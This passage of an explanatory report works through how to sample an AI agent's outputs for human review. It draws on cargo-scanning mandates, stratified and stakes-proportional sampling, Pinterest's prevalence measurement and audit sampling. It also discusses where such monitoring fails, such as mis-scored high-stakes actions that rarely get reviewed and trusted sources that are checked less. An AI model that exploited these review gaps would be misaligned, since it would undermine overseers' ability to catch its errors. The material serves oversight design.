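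A more careful CBO estimate in 2016 put the cost of scanning at all 453 foreign ports that load containers for the United States at $22 billion to $32 billion over ten years. Equipping only the 121 busiest ports, which handle 97% of the containers, and making shippers send the remaining containers through them would cost $12 billion to $22 billion. The cost could roughly double if other countries demanded the same scanning of American exports.

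CBP was on course to spend about $1.3 billion over the same period on imaging 5% of containers, or roughly $200 per container imaged. CBO estimates that full scanning would cost $80 to $220 per container. Imaging an ordinary container would therefore cost no more than imaging a suspicious one, but there are about twenty times as many ordinary containers, and each is less likely to hold anything dangerous.

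The department postponed the deadline three times. In 2012 Secretary Janet Napolitano told Congress that scanning would significantly harm trade and that foreign ports lacked the space, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. Her successor, Jeh Johnson, extended the deadline again in 2014. In a letter quoted in The Loadstar's *US port capacity*, he called full compliance, even in the long term, "highly improbable, hugely expensive" and a poor use of resources. The 2016 extension moved the deadline to 2018. The Maritime Executive's *The 100 Percent Solution* reports that this time the department said it was committed to working toward the mandate and asked for ideas on how to meet it.

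The mandate is still in the U.S. Code, which sets no limit on the number of extensions. In 2018 Congress told the department to seek proposals for better scanners at American ports at least every five years until it screens every container and scans every high-risk one. That goal matches the risk-based part of the law. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes CBP's layered, risk-based approach, in which low-risk companies face fewer inspections so that officers can concentrate on the rest.

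### Two kinds of 100% at the land border

CBP has had similar trouble with trucks and cars. In 2015 it set a requirement to scan 100% of high-risk commercial vehicles and container cargo. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) found that the agency had never clearly defined "high risk" and had not reported results against the requirement. Officials said they were unsure how CBP had intended to measure compliance. Without a fixed definition, an agency can reach 100% by classifying fewer vehicles as high-risk.

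In January 2026, CBP officials said that they had dropped this requirement in favor of measuring how long scanners are out of action and how long they run between failures. GAO accepted the change as meeting its recommendation. The new measures help CBP manage its contractors, but CBP cannot tell from them how many high-risk vehicles crossed the border unscanned.

A separate law, the Securing America's Ports Act, required CBP to produce a plan for scanning every vehicle and freight train, whatever its risk, by 2027. According to CBO's (2020) description of the bill, the plan had to include benchmarks and cost estimates, and CBP had to report on its progress each year.

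CBP is far from meeting the target. *Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), a GAO testimony to Congress, reports that between fiscal years 2020 and 2024 the share of passenger vehicles scanned rose from 2% to 8%, and the share of commercial vehicles from 16% to 27%. By February 2025, 52 of the 153 scanning systems CBP had planned to deploy were fully operational. CBP did not expect to finish installing the 153 systems until December 2029, and it had estimated that full scanning would require 434. Its plans left out nine crossings that carry almost 40% of the passenger vehicles entering from Mexico, three of them because they had no room for the machines.

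Staffing also limited scanning. Officials at all four field offices with scanners ahead of the inspection booths told GAO that they did not always have enough people to use the scanners fully. Officers have to operate the machines and read the images. About 98 million passenger vehicles entered by land in fiscal year 2024. At one minute per image, reading a scan of every vehicle would take about 900 full-time officers.

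### The argument for scanning everything

Supporters of the 2007 law point to the size of the loss an attack could cause. CBO's cost range for full scanning works out to $1.2 billion to $3.2 billion a year. The cheapest version would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack by 0.12 percentage points, while the most expensive would have to lower the chance of a $58 billion attack by 5.5 points. Nobody can measure a change of a tenth of a point in the probability of something that has never happened, so someone who expects the larger loss can reasonably support full scanning.

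Supporters of scanning every container can also doubt the targeting. The risk score depends on information from shippers and carriers, and a smuggler will try to make a shipment look ordinary. A container also changes hands many times, and anyone who handles it could tamper with it after the paperwork is complete. There have been no nuclear attacks by container from which to learn the warning signs. Scanning every container does not depend on the score, and it leaves no group of shipments that a smuggler can expect to go unscanned.

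Trusted-trader status shows why the score is hard to check. Companies in the program accounted for more than half of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023, but GAO found that they were involved in only about 1% of the security incidents, such as drug smuggling, that CBP recorded in the cargo supply chain over five years. Trusted companies may be much safer, but CBP also inspects their cargo less, so it would find fewer incidents even if they were no safer than anyone else. Its records also omit incidents that the companies themselves report. CBP took no action against one participant after an incident in 2021, and the company was involved in dozens more before CBP suspended it two years later.

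The pilots do not prove that full scanning is impossible. The three smaller ports imaged most of their containers, and rates at the large ones were low partly because those ports allowed so little scanning. GAO's complaint that the department had not properly studied feasibility also helps the law's supporters. In 2010 three members of the House demanded a port-by-port list of the obstacles, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Congressmen Set Aug. 17 Date for DHS to Spell Out Barriers* (2010).

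### The argument for targeting

Opponents reply that most of the money spent on scanning every container would go to harmless ones. Suppose 1% of harmless containers look suspicious in an image. Imaging all of the roughly 12 million containers that arrive each year would produce about 120,000 false alarms, compared with about 6,000 if CBP images only 5%. Staff have to investigate each alarm, because a scan provides no protection if nobody follows it up.

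Full scanning can also take people away from better-targeted work. British customs assigned 12 officers to the Southampton trial for six months, then withdrew them because it kept them from duties such as finding drugs. Foreign officials told GAO that the mandate would reduce security by using up resources meant for high-risk containers. Scanning also causes delays, since a container takes three to five minutes to pass through the system, and checking a radiation alarm with a handheld device takes another five to ten.

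A determined smuggler could also avoid containers. CBO lists trucks, tunnels, private yachts and aircraft as alternatives, and says it is unclear to what extent additional imaging would reduce nuclear smuggling. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, made the same objection before the law passed, arguing in *One Hundred Percent Cargo Scanning and Cargo Seals* that full scanning would create a false sense of security and a bottleneck that is easy to bypass.

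This weakens the claim that full scanning leaves no gap. The mandate closes one route at a cost of billions, which lowers the chance of an attack only to the extent that the other routes are harder to use. The evidence from the ports suggests that targeting is the better use of CBP's limited staff, as long as the agency also inspects some low-risk cargo at random. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether trusted companies have few incidents because they are safe or because nobody inspects their cargo.

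### What carries over to AI outputs

Inspecting a container involves producing an image and then reading it. For AI outputs, the first step takes almost no work, because the message or code already exists in a form that people and software can read. Most of the effort is in the second step, which takes human attention, as it did for the officers at the land border. Logging every action an agent takes therefore completes only the first step, like scanning a truck without reading the image.

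A team can reasonably scan every AI output with a language model, even though CBP could not do the equivalent with cargo containers. Defense Daily's *Technology Still Lacking To Automatically Find Threats In Shipping Containers* reports that a CBP official told House members that no available technology could automatically detect threats in containers. Language models already flag suspicious code changes, and running one on every output should cost far less than the $10 human review in the constructed example.

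False alarms still limit how much this helps. In the constructed example, class C takes 100 of the 200 weekly reviews. If a model scans the 9,900 messages and refunds and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones, it produces about 94 false alarms, which nearly fill the other 100 reviews. At 5%, it produces about 470, and the team must again rank items by stakes to choose which flagged ones to review.

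The physical and diplomatic obstacles to inspecting every container mostly do not apply to reviewing AI outputs. CBP needs the cooperation of foreign governments and port operators, while a company can usually make its own agent wait for approval. AI errors are also easier to measure, because class C produces about 26 faulty changes a year, whereas no one has data on nuclear attacks by container. After a year or two of full review, the team would have a fair estimate of the error rate and could reconsider whether to review every change.

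The timing of review matters less for most AI errors than for a nuclear weapon in a container. CBO estimated that imaging every container at American ports would add only $4 billion to $8 billion in costs over ten years, but a weapon could go off in the port before anyone imaged it. In the earlier example of a faulty payment-system change, a reviewer who reads the change an hour after it takes effect still saves $13,200 of the $14,600 at stake. Review beforehand is essential only when an error does most of its harm at once or can't be undone, as with a large transfer to a stranger's account.

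Meta's looser limit for automated sources of code with a good safety record works on the same principle as CTPAT and has the same weakness. If a source earns trusted status by having few known errors and people then check it less, its record will tend to stay good even if its work gets worse, because reviewers will find fewer of its errors. The team therefore needs to keep reviewing a random share of what trusted sources produce.

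A team can avoid CBP's problem with "high risk" by defining the certainty tier in terms that software can check against the log, such as "any change to a contract or the payment system" or "any action with stakes above $5,000". The team can then count how many items qualified and how many of them a reviewer read. "Any sensitive action" is too vague for this, because two people could get different counts.

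The team also has to decide in advance what to do if the tier has more changes than reviewers can read. If the agent starts making 300 class C changes a week, then even if all 200 reviews go to them, 100 will go unread, with an expected loss of $7,300, and no refunds will be reviewed. The team could hold the surplus until a reviewer is free, which delays legitimate work, or limit what a single change can do so that fewer belong in the tier. If it lets some through unread, it should choose which 200 to review at random. Each change then has a two-thirds chance of being reviewed, and the reviewers can still estimate the losses from the unread ones.

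## Drawing a weighted sample and estimating from it

After reading every class C change in the constructed example, reviewers have 100 reviews a week left for 9,900 messages and refunds. Errors in those 9,900 items cost $16,200 a week on average. Reviewers will leave most of the items unread, but they can still estimate the cost of the errors if they choose the 100 items at random and know each item's chance of selection.

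### Dividing the reviews among strata

In stratified sampling, reviewers draw a separate random sample from each stratum. They multiply the average loss in each sample by the number of items in that stratum, then add the results. If they read 60 refunds and find two faulty ones that lost $800 in total, the average loss is $800 / 60, or about $13.33, and the estimate for all 900 refunds is $12,000. Jerzy Neyman (1934) pointed out that this method needs no assumptions about the makeup of the strata, as long as every stratum is sampled.

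Neyman also worked out that a fixed number of reviews should be divided among strata in proportion to N × S, where N is the number of items in a stratum and S is the standard deviation of their losses, a measure of how widely the losses vary. With n reviews, a stratum adds roughly (N × S)² / n to the variance of the estimated total, so one more review there reduces the variance by about (N × S / n)². If this reduction were larger for refunds than for messages, moving a review from messages to refunds would improve the estimate. The best division therefore makes N × S / n equal in every stratum.

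If an error always loses an item's full stakes, the standard deviation is the stakes times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the error rate. The true error rates in the example give:

| Class | Items (N) | Standard deviation (S) | N × S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine messages | 9,000 | $4.36 | $39,200 |
| B: refunds | 900 | $56 | $50,400 |
| C: contract or payment-system changes | 100 | $1,030 | $103,000 |

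Class C's share of 200 reviews would be 107, but the class contains only 100 outputs, so reviewers read all of them. Dividing the other 100 reviews in the ratio of the two remaining products gives about 56 refunds and 44 messages.

When some reviews cost more than others, the optimal number of reviews in each stratum is also inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per review, according to Statistics Poland's *Neyman allocation*. If a refund took four times as long to check as a message, and so cost four times as much, reviewers would check about 0.64 refunds for each message instead of 1.3.

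This allocation also uses the square root of the error rate, so the error rate affects it less than the stakes do. Doubling an item's stakes doubles its chance of review, but doubling a small error rate raises that chance by only about 40%. Ye and colleagues use a similar square-root rule to divide human labels among survey questions. Their measure of how badly AI predictions missed people's answers varied tenfold across the 68 questions, so the ideal number of labels varied only about threefold. This helps explain why they saved so few labels on the real survey.

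Neyman warned that an allocation based on a wrong guess about the strata can do worse than sampling every stratum at the same rate. He recommended the equal rate when nobody knows in advance what the survey will measure. But he also described a survey of Polish workers' families in which the number of workers in a district was a good guide to allocation, because nearly everything the organizers wanted to measure varied with it. The stakes of an AI output can also guide allocation.

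### Sampling in proportion to stakes

Stakes-proportional sampling gives each item a chance of review in proportion to its stakes. The example has $2 million of stakes and 200 reviews, or one review per $10,000. A class C change has stakes of $14,600, which would give it a 146% chance, so reviewers must check every one. Those checks use 100 reviews and leave another 100 for the remaining $540,000 of stakes, or one per $5,400. A refund then has a 7.4% chance of selection ($400 / $5,400) and a message has a 0.37% chance ($20 / $5,400). On average, these 100 reviews cover about 67 refunds and 33 messages.

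This method requires no error rates, and ignoring them makes the estimate only slightly less precise in the example. The standard error, the typical gap between the estimate and the truth from random sampling, is about $9,000 with 67 refunds and 33 messages, compared with $8,800 under Neyman allocation. If the two classes had the same error rate, both methods would split the sample between them in the same way.

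A flat 2% sample has a standard error of about $73,000, three times the loss it is meant to estimate. To match the precision of the stakes-proportional sample, reviewers would have to review about 5,700 of the 10,000 items, chosen at random, every week. Nearly all the difference comes from the rare faulty changes in class C.

The exact split between refunds and messages matters much less. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* studies compromises between Neyman allocation and sampling every stratum at the same rate, and proves that precision changes little near the best one. In the example, a split halfway between these two allocations would be 67 messages and 33 refunds. This reverses the stakes-proportional sample, yet the standard error would be only 12% above the minimum. A team can therefore start with rough stakes and improve the split as it learns the error rates.

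### Projecting from the sample to the total

Items with different chances of selection cannot count equally in the estimate. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed dividing each observed value by its item's inclusion probability and adding the results:

Estimated total loss = Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ), summed over the reviewed items

In this formula, yᵢ is the loss that item i would cause and πᵢ is its inclusion probability. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* calls 1/πᵢ the item's design weight. It is roughly the number of items that each reviewed item represents. A message with a 0.37% chance of selection represents 270 messages, while a class C change represents only itself.

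A faulty refund that loses $400 has a 7.4% chance of selection. If selected, it adds $400 / 0.074, or about $5,400, to the estimate. Otherwise, it adds nothing. Its average contribution over all possible samples is therefore 7.4% of $5,400, or $400, the true loss. In general, item i contributes yᵢ / πᵢ with probability πᵢ, so its average contribution is yᵢ. The estimate is unbiased because these averages add up to the true total.

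The proof fails for an item with no chance of selection. It contributes zero to the estimate whatever its loss, and increasing the weights of other items cannot correct this without an assumption about how similar they are. If reviewers never read messages, even years of data will not reveal the losses in them. In the Polish survey, workers might make up 60% of the people in one group of districts and 5% in another. Neyman advised against always leaving out the second group, because it could contain just as many workers in total, with different family circumstances.

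A stakes score of zero also unintentionally excludes an output from the sample. Auditors have the same problem when they sample in proportion to recorded value, so the National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* recommends examining zero-value items separately.

Under stakes-proportional sampling, any wholly wrong item outside class C adds $5,400 to the estimate, whether it is a refund ($400 / 0.074) or a message ($20 / 0.0037). In an average week, reviewers find about three errors in their 100 reviews, which gives an estimate of $16,200 for the two classes. They then add the losses they found in class C at face value. To estimate how much harm got through, they subtract the losses they prevented.

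An estimate based on three errors is very imprecise. With a standard error of $9,000, a single week's figure could easily be half or double the true one. Averaging 13 weeks reduces the standard error to about $2,500, which is enough to distinguish a weekly loss of $16,000 from one of $25,000, provided the agent's error rates stay fairly stable.

In about 5% of weeks, the 100 reviews find no errors. The estimate for messages and refunds is then zero, and the usual formula also gives a standard error of zero, even though the unreviewed ones may contain errors. Auditors often find few or no errors in a sample, so they developed upper bounds on the total that stay above zero even then.

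Calculating the standard error from a sample also requires that every pair of items has some chance of being sampled together. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) explains this for randomized experiments, where researchers can't estimate the product of two outcomes that they never observe together. Reviewers need at least two items from every stratum they sample, because they can't tell how much refunds vary if they read only one.

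### What a wrong score does

Suppose one action a week looks like a routine message but is a faulty change that loses $14,600. The edited template that went to 40,000 customers was an error of this kind. With a stakes score of $20, the action has a 0.37% chance of review. If reviewers draw it, it adds $14,600 / 0.0037, or about $3.9 million, to the estimate.

The estimate is still unbiased, since 0.37% of $3.9 million is $14,600. But reviewers would draw such an action only about once every 270 weeks, or a little over five years. Until then, the estimates would be $14,600 too low on average, and reviewers couldn't tell from the sample. In the week they drew one, the estimate would be more than a hundred times too high. This action raises the standard error from $9,000 to about $240,000.

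*The Circus Example*, a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu, shows how absurd an unbiased estimate can be. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one. He plans to weigh Sambo, an elephant of average size, and multiply by 50. His statistician insists on a random choice and gives Sambo a 99% chance of selection and each of the others one chance in 4,900. If they draw Sambo, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate for the herd is barely more than Sambo's weight. If they draw Jumbo, the largest elephant, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The average over all possible draws is exactly right, but every individual estimate is far off.

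A common correction, Hájek's estimator, would have prevented the statistician's absurd estimate. It divides the weighted sum by the sum of the sampling weights, then multiplies by the known number of items. If he drew Jumbo, it would give 50 times Jumbo's weight, which is too high but not ridiculous. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) lists Hájek's estimator among several methods that cancel part of the randomness in the Horvitz-Thompson estimate. The correction does almost nothing about the disguised payment change, because that action has the same sampling weight as every other message in the sample. The sum of the weights therefore looks normal, and the estimate remains near $3.9 million.

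### Limiting the damage

One remedy is to keep every inclusion probability above some minimum, which slightly reduces precision. *Variance estimation and asymptotic confidence bands for the mean estimator* (2012) suggests this, using the example of a population of 15,055 electricity users. About ten of them had very high consumption at some point and very small chances of selection. The sample rarely included any of these users, but when it did, they badly distorted the variance estimate.

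When most items have low stakes, a high floor uses many of the reviews on them. Giving every message at least a 1% chance of being reviewed would use 90 of the 100 available reviews, leaving ten for refunds. A floor of 0.5% would use 45, which is close to Neyman allocation.

Another remedy is to make the weights less unequal by using a power of the stakes below one, such as the square root. With square roots, a refund is about 4.5 times as likely to be reviewed as a message, instead of 20 times. The table compares ways to use the 100 reviews outside class C. The standard errors assume all the scores are right, and the last column shows how much the disguised $14,600 error would add to the estimate if the sample included it.

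| Chance of review | Messages | Refunds | Standard error | Projection of the disguised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to stakes | 33 | 67 | $9,000 | $3.9 million |
| Neyman allocation | 44 | 56 | $8,800 | $3.0 million |
| In proportion to the square root of stakes | 69 | 31 | $10,100 | $1.9 million |
| Equal for every item | 91 | 9 | $17,200 | $1.4 million |

Square roots look like a good compromise for a team that doubts its scores. They halve the shock and increase the ordinary standard error by only about 11%. Still, no division of 100 reviews can make the disguised error harmless. Even if every item had the same chance, the error would add over a million dollars, and reviewers would find it only about once in two years. Better scores would help more, so reviewers should record what each item they read could have cost and investigate any large difference from its score.

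A team can also change the estimate after drawing the sample. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018) proposes raising the smallest inclusion probabilities to a threshold when calculating the total. Using 1% instead of 0.37% for messages would cut the disguised error's projection to $1.46 million, but it would also cut the projection of every ordinary faulty message from $5,400 to $2,000. The estimate for class A would then average $3,300 instead of $9,000, so this method is a poor choice if the team wants to know how much harm small errors cause.

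Analysts often calculate Leslie Kish's effective sample size to see whether a few items dominate an estimate. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. A hundred items with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one of them has 100 times the weight of each of the others, the figure falls to about four, so the hundred reviews are roughly as informative as four equally weighted ones. The measure can't detect the disguised payment change, because it depends on the weights and not on what reviewers find.

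### Pinterest's measurement of harmful content

Pinterest, a platform for sharing images, uses these methods every day to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which the company had run for over a year. They define prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to violating content:

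Prevalence = Σ (views of item j × Yⱼ) / Σ (views of item j)

Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 otherwise. One violating image with a million views counts as much as a thousand violating images with a thousand views each, and an image that nobody saw doesn't count. Views are a simple measure of stakes that reflects how many times people were exposed to a violation but not how bad it was.

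Violations are rare, so a sample based only on views would contain few of them. Pinterest also uses a risk score from the models that help enforce its policies. Each item's sampling weight is:

Weight = viewsᵛ × (scoreᵞ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and the risk score affect selection. Pinterest sets both to 1, so an item with twice the views or twice the score has about twice the chance of selection. The small constant ε sets a floor, so even an item with a score near zero has some chance of selection. New items without a score can get the day's median score so that they can be sampled too.

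People may view tens of millions of items in a day, so the software draws the sample as it reads through the log. For each item, it picks a random number between 0 and 1, takes the negative of its logarithm and divides by the item's weight. The items with the smallest results form the sample, so items with larger weights are more likely to be chosen. As it reads, the software needs to keep in memory only the items with the smallest results so far.

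To estimate prevalence, Pinterest divides each sampled item's views by its selection probability. It adds up the results for the violating items and divides by the sum for all sampled items. An item that the risk score made twice as likely to be sampled gets half the weight. The score affects the estimate's precision but does not determine what counts as a violation. The same sample can provide separate estimates by country, age of the content, or where on the platform people saw it.

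In three policy areas at Pinterest, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample to 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times the share from sampling by views alone. This should carry over to human review, because Pinterest's sampling method does not depend on who reviews the sample. A human team with an equally good risk score could find six to eleven times as many violations with the same number of reviews and still estimate the total.

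A sample with more violations can give a less precise estimate. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% were violations, and drew samples of 10,000 with different values of γ. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the range of estimates 46% narrower. At γ = 2, the range narrowed by about another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the actual sample size. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the range was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. The effective sample size had fallen to about 1%, and a few violations with low risk scores and very large weights dominated the estimates. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

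Pinterest also simulated a risk score that gets worse at separating violations from harmless items. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the range of estimates widened by 27% under moderate deterioration and 63% under severe. The effective sample size hardly changed, so Pinterest also tracks the number of violations in each sample, which fell by more than half in the severe case. On real data, the company compares estimates based on the old and new scores whenever it updates the risk model.

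### Who labels the sample

At Pinterest, a language model decides whether each sampled item breaks the policy, based on the image, the accompanying text and instructions that policy experts have checked. Pinterest previously used the majority vote of three human reviewers. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change made labeling over 30 times cheaper and ten times faster.

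Much of the system's precision comes from the number of labels. In one policy area, Pinterest labels about 10,000 items a day and can detect a 5% change in prevalence from one week to the next. The smallest detectable change is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so a human team that labeled 100 items a day with the same method could detect only changes of about 50% or more. Pinterest's results therefore do not suggest that a small human sample can track a rare problem closely.

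Faster labeling helps only if the labels are good enough. Dobi and colleagues show how errors by the model affect the estimate:

Measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

The model finds a fraction r of the violations and wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless items. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, with r at 90% and f at 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the true figure. About half of the items it flags are false alarms. Missing 10% of the violations has a much smaller effect on the estimate.

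Pinterest tests the model before using it on a new policy and keeps testing it afterwards. People check a random subsample of each day's items, drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample. A convenient set of test cases would not show how much the model's mistakes affect the estimate, because the model may make more of them on widely seen or risky content. Pinterest also tests the model on items labeled by policy experts. If prevalence rises suddenly, the company has the model relabel the same sample and sends experts the violations that most affect the estimate.

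The human checks make it possible to correct the estimate by solving the equation for the true prevalence, which equals (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f). Pinterest usually reports the uncorrected figure, but as a rule of thumb it applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

Estimating a very small false-alarm rate f takes many human reviews. If the true rate is 0.1%, reviewers checking 10,000 harmless items will find about ten false alarms, but could easily find four or sixteen by chance. If the true prevalence of violations is also 0.1%, that range would leave the corrected estimate uncertain by more than half. A language model can label the main sample cheaply, but measuring rare violations this way still requires either thousands of human checks or strong evidence that false alarms are much rarer than violations.

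Tian and colleagues compared models with a single non-expert reviewer on a set of adult content labeled by experts, with similar numbers of violations and harmless items. With one set of instructions, GPT-5 found 13.5 percentage points more of the violations than the reviewer did but wrongly flagged 16.5 points more of the harmless items. With instructions to avoid false alarms, it wrongly flagged 0.5 points fewer of the harmless items than the reviewer but found 10.3 points fewer of the violations. Changing the instructions could therefore change the measured prevalence substantially even if the content stayed the same.

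Dobi and colleagues later tested newer models. A majority vote of three model labels came close to a single human reviewer in both policy areas they examined. In one area, the model vote flagged fewer harmless items than the single reviewer but missed 5 percentage points more of the violations. A majority vote of three people was better than either. A team that relies on one human reader per item will also record some errors that aren't there and miss others. The same correction works for human labels, but only if experts check some of them.

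Outsiders can't check how accurate Pinterest's estimates are because the company keeps the actual prevalence figures confidential. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that reuses the daily samples to measure the effects of experiments on the platform. In about 300 checks, its 95% intervals contained the figure obtained from a language model's labels 92% of the time, which is close to the target. But any consistent mistakes by the language model would affect both the system's estimates and the figures they were checked against.

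False alarms would matter even more for the rarest errors in the constructed example. Suppose that a language model finds 90% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct items. The estimated error rate would be 2.8% instead of 2% for refunds, and 1.4% instead of 0.5% for class C, almost three times the true rate. People could remove the false alarms by reading everything the model flags. To learn how many errors it misses, they would also have to read a random sample of the items it passes.

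## Monetary unit sampling, step by step

When a sample contains no errors, as happens in about one week in 20 in the constructed example, an ordinary estimate and its standard error are both zero. Auditors solved this problem with monetary unit sampling, which selects individual dollars instead of invoices or accounts and gives an upper limit on error that is above zero even when the sample contains no errors.

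### Why ordinary estimates failed

One older method, mean-per-unit estimation, avoids a standard error of zero by ignoring the recorded amounts. The auditor averages the correct values of the sampled items and multiplies by the number of items in the account. Suppose an account lists 1,000 invoices totaling $1 million, and an auditor samples 50 that average $1,100. Even if all 50 are correct, the estimated total is $1.1 million, which is $100,000 more than recorded.

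Kenneth Stringer, who worked on the problem at the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells from the late 1950s, thought that every sample without errors should lead to the same conclusion. The National Academies report credits him and Frederick Stephan of Princeton University with a method that achieves this. Stringer described it to statisticians in 1963. In the Netherlands, van Heerden had published a similar procedure in 1961 that sampled guilders, but American accountants were slow to learn of it.

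A study by Neter and Loebbecke later showed how unreliable the older methods were. They took four real sets of accounts, created versions with different error rates, and drew 600 samples of 100 items from each version. Swinamer (1996) reproduces the results in *Statistical Methods in Auditing*. One common method projected the average error in the sample to the whole account. When 0.5% of items were wrong, its intervals contained the true total only 21% to 31% of the time, when they should have done so about 95% of the time. Mean-per-unit intervals contained it 82% to 94% of the time, but the estimates were typically off by 18% to 36% of the account's total, which is too rough for an auditor looking for a misstatement of a few percent.

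Selecting items in proportion to their value did not solve the problem. In one set of accounts, intervals from such samples contained the true total only 5% of the time. Adding two standard errors to an estimate like those in the previous section therefore doesn't give a safe upper limit. Using this formula on a sample with two or three small errors means assuming that the errors outside the sample are small too, when the auditor is trying to find out whether they are.

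Larger samples make the upper limit more reliable, but only slowly. The National Academies report includes a simulation by Frost and Tamura in which 1% of items were wrong. With samples of 100, the true error exceeded the upper limit 49% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. With samples of 800, it exceeded the limit 14% of the time.

### Drawing the sample

Suppose the team in the constructed example wants to check that a week's losses are below $100,000, a much looser limit than the $20,000 used earlier. It wants 95% confidence, which means that if the losses were really $100,000, the agent would pass no more than 5% of the time. If the team expects no errors, the procedure is:

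1. Multiply the total stakes by 3.0 and divide by the tolerable loss. This gives 3.0 × $2,000,000 / $100,000, or a sample of 60.
2. Divide the total stakes by the sample size to get the sampling interval, $33,333.
3. List the items and keep a running total of their stakes.
4. Pick a random dollar in the first interval, then take every 33,333rd dollar after it.
5. Review the item that contains each selected dollar and record its tainting, which is the error as a fraction of the item's stakes.
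6. Calculate an upper bound on the total loss and compare it with the tolerable loss.

The factor of 3.0 comes from the chance that a sample finds no losses. If losses were $100,000, or 5% of the dollars at stake, the chance that n randomly chosen dollars would miss all the lost ones is 0.95ⁿ, or roughly e^(−0.05n). This falls to 5% when 0.05n is about 3.0, so n is 60. The PCAOB standard has an equivalent example for tests of a company's controls. If auditors can tolerate a failure rate of 5% and find no failures in 60 cases, they may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low.

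Suppose the log lists the class C changes first and the random start is dollar 12,000. The first change covers dollars 1 to 14,600, so reviewers check it. The next selected dollar, 45,333, falls in the fourth change, and the one after that in the sixth. Over the whole log, the draws select 44 changes, 11 refunds and 5 messages. An item with stakes above $33,333 would always be selected, and auditors examine such items separately.

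A fixed interval can coincide with a pattern in the log. If the interval were $33,200 and the agent issued $400 refunds in batches of 83, every draw would select the refund at the same position in its batch. Swinamer describes an alternative, cell sampling, that avoids this problem. The auditor picks a new random dollar within each interval, so the sample is still spread across the whole account.

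### Calculating the upper bound

If reviewers find no errors in the 60 items, the upper bound is 3.0 × $33,333, or $100,000, and the agent only just passes. Suppose instead they find one error, a $400 refund that should have been $300. Its tainting is 25%, because $100 of the $400 was overpaid. Every dollar in the refund counts as 25% wrong, so it does not matter which dollar the draw selected.

The most widely used formula for this case is the Stringer bound:

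Upper bound = I × [R₀ + (R₁ − R₀)t₁ + (R₂ − R₁)t₂ + … + (Rₘ − Rₘ₋₁)tₘ]

I is the sampling interval, m is the number of errors, and t₁ to tₘ are their taintings, from largest to smallest. The R values are upper limits from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. If reviewers find one error, for example, R₁ is the highest average number of errors per sample that is still plausible at 95% confidence. Rounded to the nearest 0.05, the values are:

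| Errors found | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R at 95% confidence | 3.00 | 4.75 | 6.30 | 7.75 | 9.15 |

If the refund had been a total loss, the bound would rise from $100,000 to 4.75 × $33,333, or about $158,300. With 25% tainting, it rises by only a quarter as much:

$33,333 × [3.00 + (4.75 − 3.00) × 0.25] ≈ $114,600

The agent fails because the bound exceeds $100,000. A second error with 50% tainting would go first in the formula and raise the bound to about $142,100. R rises by less with each new error, so putting the largest tainting first gives the highest and most cautious bound.

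Failing the test shows only that the sample is too small to rule out losses of $100,000. The best estimate from the 25% error is 0.25 × $33,333, or about $8,300, and the rest of the $114,600 is an allowance for errors the sample may have missed. With 69 reviews and the same single error, the agent would have passed.

### Why a good agent can fail

The true expected loss in the constructed example is $23,500 a week, less than a quarter of the limit. Yet a sample of 60 contains at least one error in about half of all weeks, and any error makes the agent fail. Auditors call failing an acceptable account incorrect rejection. Under the PCAOB standard, it mainly affects the audit's efficiency, since further work would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right conclusion. Incorrect acceptance, or passing an account that is materially wrong, makes the audit ineffective.

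The *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing* lists planning for an error rate of zero as one of the weaknesses of these methods. A team that expects some errors should start with a larger sample. Lakis and Masiulevičius (2017), in *Limitations and Application Possibilities of the Monetory Unit Audit Sampling Method*, give the usual formula:

Sample size = (recorded total × reliability factor) / (tolerable misstatement − expected misstatement × expansion factor)

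The reliability factor is the 3.0 used above, and it rises to 4.61 for 99% confidence. The expansion factor allows for uncertainty in the expected errors. Auditors look it up in a table, and it is about 1.6 at 95% confidence. With an expected loss of $23,500, the sample grows from 60 to 97. The larger sample can include one total loss and still pass, and it passes in about two weeks out of three.

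The $20,000 limit is much harder to test because it is close to the true loss. If reviewers check every class C change and spend their other 100 reviews on messages and refunds, the interval for that remainder is $5,400. A clean sample would give an upper bound of $16,200, but one total loss would raise it to about $25,700. In an average week, reviewers find three, and the bound is about $41,900. Although the expected loss from messages and refunds is $16,200, a single week's sample will almost never show that it is below $20,000. At the average error rate, the team would need to combine about 21 weeks of samples, and the result would mean little if the agent changed in that time.

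### Errors in real accounts

How large a sample an audit needs depends on how common errors are and how large they tend to be. The National Academies report describes a study by Johnson, Leitch and Neter of 55 audits of accounts receivable (money that customers owe) and 26 audits of inventory. A later study of the same data measured the share of dollars that belonged to items with errors:
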